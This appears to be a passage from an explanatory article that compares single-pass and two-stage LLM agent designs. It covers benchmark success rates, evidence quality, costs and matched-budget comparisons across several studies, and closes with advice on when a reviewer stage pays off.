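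### A weak Context Manager makes a strong Brain worse

The table's Opus results come from runs in which Opus was also the Context Manager. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, the system did worse than plain ReAct on both benchmarks. "Recent history" is the maximum number of past steps given to the Brain in full.

| Benchmark | Context Manager | Recent history | Change from ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
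| GAIA | Haiku | 25 steps | −3.0 |
| | Haiku | 50 steps | −5.0 |
| | Opus | 25 steps | +0.2 |
| | Opus | 50 steps | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench | Haiku, basic prompt | 25 steps | −4.7 |
| | Haiku, improved prompt | 25 steps | −1.8 |
| | Haiku, improved prompt | 50 steps | −1.1 |
| | Opus, improved prompt | 25 steps | −2.4 |
| | Opus, improved prompt | 50 steps | −0.3 |

The 5.0-point loss on GAIA is statistically significant. In that version, Haiku vetoed 96% of the final answers that Opus submitted. The judge rated about 80% of Haiku's GAIA summaries as good, compared with 94% to 97% of Opus's. On SWE-bench, the basic prompt only asked whether the objectives were verifiably complete. The improved prompt required evidence such as passing tests, and adding this requirement recovered more of the loss than any other single change.

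A better summariser did not make up for missing history. On SWE-bench with 25 steps, replacing Haiku with Opus as the summariser made the result slightly worse. Vohra and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence that the Brain previously had access to. Their main table uses the best configuration for Opus on each benchmark, which they identified on the test tasks themselves. A developer who had to choose a configuration in advance could easily have picked one that lowered performance.

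### Some single-pass successes were guesses

Agents with equal success rates can differ in how they reach their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether evidence supported the agents' answers, without knowing which answers were correct. With Opus 4.5 as the Brain, 61.3% of ReAct's runs on GAIA had complete evidence, compared with 69.7% of DeReAct's. ReAct admitted to guessing in 21.0% of runs, and DeReAct in 15.1%.

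Most of the admitted guesses were wrong, but they made up 5.6% of ReAct's correct answers, and 20% of its correct answers lacked complete evidence. Vohra and colleagues also looked at questions that ReAct answered correctly but DeReAct failed after a veto. ReAct had complete evidence for only a fifth of these questions, although the percentages imply that there were only about 14 questions in this group.

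A lucky guess earns full marks on a benchmark, but a shop that has to justify its refunds might prefer an agent that keeps checking, even if the agent is right no more often. DeReAct offers some support for using a second pass for this reason, but the effect is modest. On SWE-bench, the share of runs with appropriate testing rose from 78.2% to 80.8%.

### A better model was usually the better buy

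Vohra and colleagues report the cost of each run at list prices without caching. They let agents take up to 1,000 steps, so a few very long runs raise the means. The table therefore also gives medians in brackets.

| Agent | GAIA success | GAIA cost | SWE-bench success | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ReAct | 34.9% | $0.02 ($0.01) | 37.0% | $0.32 ($0.13) |
| Qwen3, DeReAct | 41.4% | $3.67 ($0.35) | 44.0% | $2.79 ($1.63) |
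| Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | 50.3% | $0.57 ($0.13) | 48.9% | $3.55 ($2.91) |
| Sonnet 4.5, DeReAct | 54.5% | $5.08 ($0.43) | 54.1% | $5.38 ($2.82) |
| Opus 4.5, ReAct | 61.6% | $1.70 ($0.21) | 65.9% | $3.94 ($2.60) |
| Opus 4.5, DeReAct | 62.6% | $4.85 ($0.64) | 65.6% | $3.94 ($2.49) |

On GAIA, plain Sonnet beat Qwen3 with the extra stages by 9 points, at about a sixth of the mean cost. On SWE-bench, plain Sonnet beat Qwen3 with the extra stages by 5 points but cost 27% more. Plain Opus beat Sonnet with the extra stages on both benchmarks and cost less on both. A team that can choose its model should therefore try a stronger one before adding stages.

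Much of the expense came from longer runs. Qwen3's median run on GAIA grew from 7 steps to 28, and at least 5% of its DeReAct runs reached the 1,000-step limit. With Opus on SWE-bench, the median fell from 38 steps to 35 and the mean cost stayed the same. Vohra and colleagues point out that the costs might differ with caching, because ReAct only adds to its history while DeReAct keeps changing the Brain's input.

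### Testing the split with the same budget

DeReAct's gains mix the effect of separate stages with the effect of more computation. Let $S_1(B)$ be the success rate of a single call with a budget of $B$ reasoning tokens, and $S_2(B)$ that of two stages with the same total. If a study adds a stage with its own budget $B_2$ to an agent that had $B_1$, the measured gain is

$$S_2(B_1 + B_2) - S_1(B_1) = \big[S_2(B_1 + B_2) - S_1(B_1 + B_2)\big] + \big[S_1(B_1 + B_2) - S_1(B_1)\big]$$

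The first bracket is the value of the split, and the second is the single agent's gain from more reasoning alone. To isolate the value of the split, a test must run the single agent with the whole budget, spent on either a longer chain of thought or built-in thinking.

In Tran and Kiela's experiments, a debate between agents with 5,000 thinking tokens answered 42.0% of questions correctly, 3 points more than a single agent with 500. That advantage disappeared when the single agent also had 5,000 tokens and answered 42.7% correctly.

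The single agent scored slightly higher than a chain of agents with a budget of 500 tokens, and 3 to 4 points higher with budgets of 1,000 to 10,000. With only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, it scored 7.4 points lower. The budgets were upper limits, and the chain often used more of its budget than the single agent did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the chain wrote about twice as much visible reasoning, so the difference in token use, if anything, gave the chain an advantage.

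The chain came out ahead when Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the words in the context or replaced them with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences. A separate pass might therefore help an agent more when its context is badly garbled, as in a poor scan, than when it is merely long.

They also tried a form of review inside a single call, prompting the model to identify ambiguities, suggest interpretations and choose one before answering. On the harder benchmark, with 2,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 33.4% to 36.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.2% to 44.9%, but lowered Qwen3-30B from 27.1% to 23.9%. For the Gemini models, changing one prompt produced a gain that might have seemed to need a second stage.

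### Matched comparisons with tools

Tran and Kiela's agents only answered questions. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on tasks that require tools, from financial research to software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds.

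On average, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored an average of 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, because its members could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

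The planning task is the better guide to a two-stage agent because both involve steps done in sequence. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. The team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. A reviewer stage wastes effort in the same way if it describes the situation when the next action is already obvious.

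Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That figure comes from a statistical model that explains only 37% of the variation in new data. In their own results, single agents scored 0.629 on a set of office tasks, which is above the threshold, yet one kind of team improved on that score by 5.6%. The threshold also can't be used to predict how much a reviewer would help, because none of the teams paired a reviewer with an actor.

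The matching was also imperfect, because the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents. This makes their poor average result stronger evidence against them.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* comes closest to testing separate calls directly, because it keeps the roles the same and changes only whether they share one conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy in the shared conversation was within 2 points of the separate calls in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was a drop from 72.1 to 68.4 on HotpotQA for one set of roles. Keeping the prompts in separate conversations therefore made little difference, though having several prompts may still help.

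### The "think" tool and built-in thinking

Anthropic once recommended something close to a second pass for its own models and later changed its advice. *The "think" tool* (March 2025) introduced the tool mentioned earlier, which only adds reasoning text between other tool calls. The tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on $\tau$-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark.

The tool, combined with a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about requests, raised the success rate on the airline tasks from 37.0% to 57.0%. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised it from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic also found an improvement in the chance of succeeding in every one of up to five attempts at the same task. This suggests that the tool made the agent more reliable, which is the goal of two-stage designs.

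But the tool alone doesn't explain the large airline gain. Without the examples, it did about as well as extended thinking, Anthropic's name for built-in thinking at the time. Anthropic didn't report testing extended thinking with the same examples, so much of the 20-point gain may come from the examples. Anthropic also found that the tool didn't help with single tool calls or simple instructions. In the later tests, forcing several models to use such a tool before every step didn't consistently improve results either.

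In December 2025, Anthropic added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and offered similar benefits with better performance. The note includes no new measurements, but it is a reason to use extended thinking as the baseline for any new two-stage agent.

### Does the gain disappear as models improve?

DeReAct's gains shrank as the Brain got stronger. An older study, *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), found something similar when it let agents reflect on failed attempts and try again. Models trained to reason at length typically came close to their best result after one or two rounds of reflection, while ordinary models often needed four or five. At writing plans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 60% to 80%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 94% to 100%.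 Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since DeepSeek-R1 could gain only 6 points. The agents also received feedback on their failures, which a reviewer stage doesn't have before the first action.

None of the studies named here tests a two-stage agent on the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest Brain in DeReAct was Opus 4.5. Sawarni and colleagues tested the most recent agent with a reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, which is a small model. In their randomised tests, reviewing its lookups had an average effect close to zero.

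The trend suggests that a general-purpose second pass would add little to the newest models, which make fewer simple mistakes, usually think before they act, and lose little accuracy when they write an action directly in a structured format. The trend may not hold on harder tasks, where even these models often fail. The value of a second pass there would depend on whether it can recognise the failures.

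### When the evidence favours a second pass

A second pass is most useful when an agent often makes mistakes that another call can detect from the available evidence, such as skipping a required check, writing an invalid command or stopping before the evidence supports an answer. If the second call can overrule the agent's judgement, it should be at least as capable as the agent. A smaller model may be good enough for narrow checks, as Haiku was when it checked Qwen3's commands on SWE-bench.

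A second pass also makes more sense when the team can't switch to a better model, for instance because customer data has to stay on the company's own computers. If built-in thinking is available, the team should try that and a better prompt first. A separate review can still be worthwhile when people or software must inspect the reasoning before the action runs, since developers can't edit a model's built-in thinking.

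Finally, the action has to matter enough to justify the wait. The online shop's agent could look up orders in a single pass and use a second call only before it pays a refund. Before adopting this, the shop should run both versions on the same past requests with equal budgets and count how many refunds each gets wrong.
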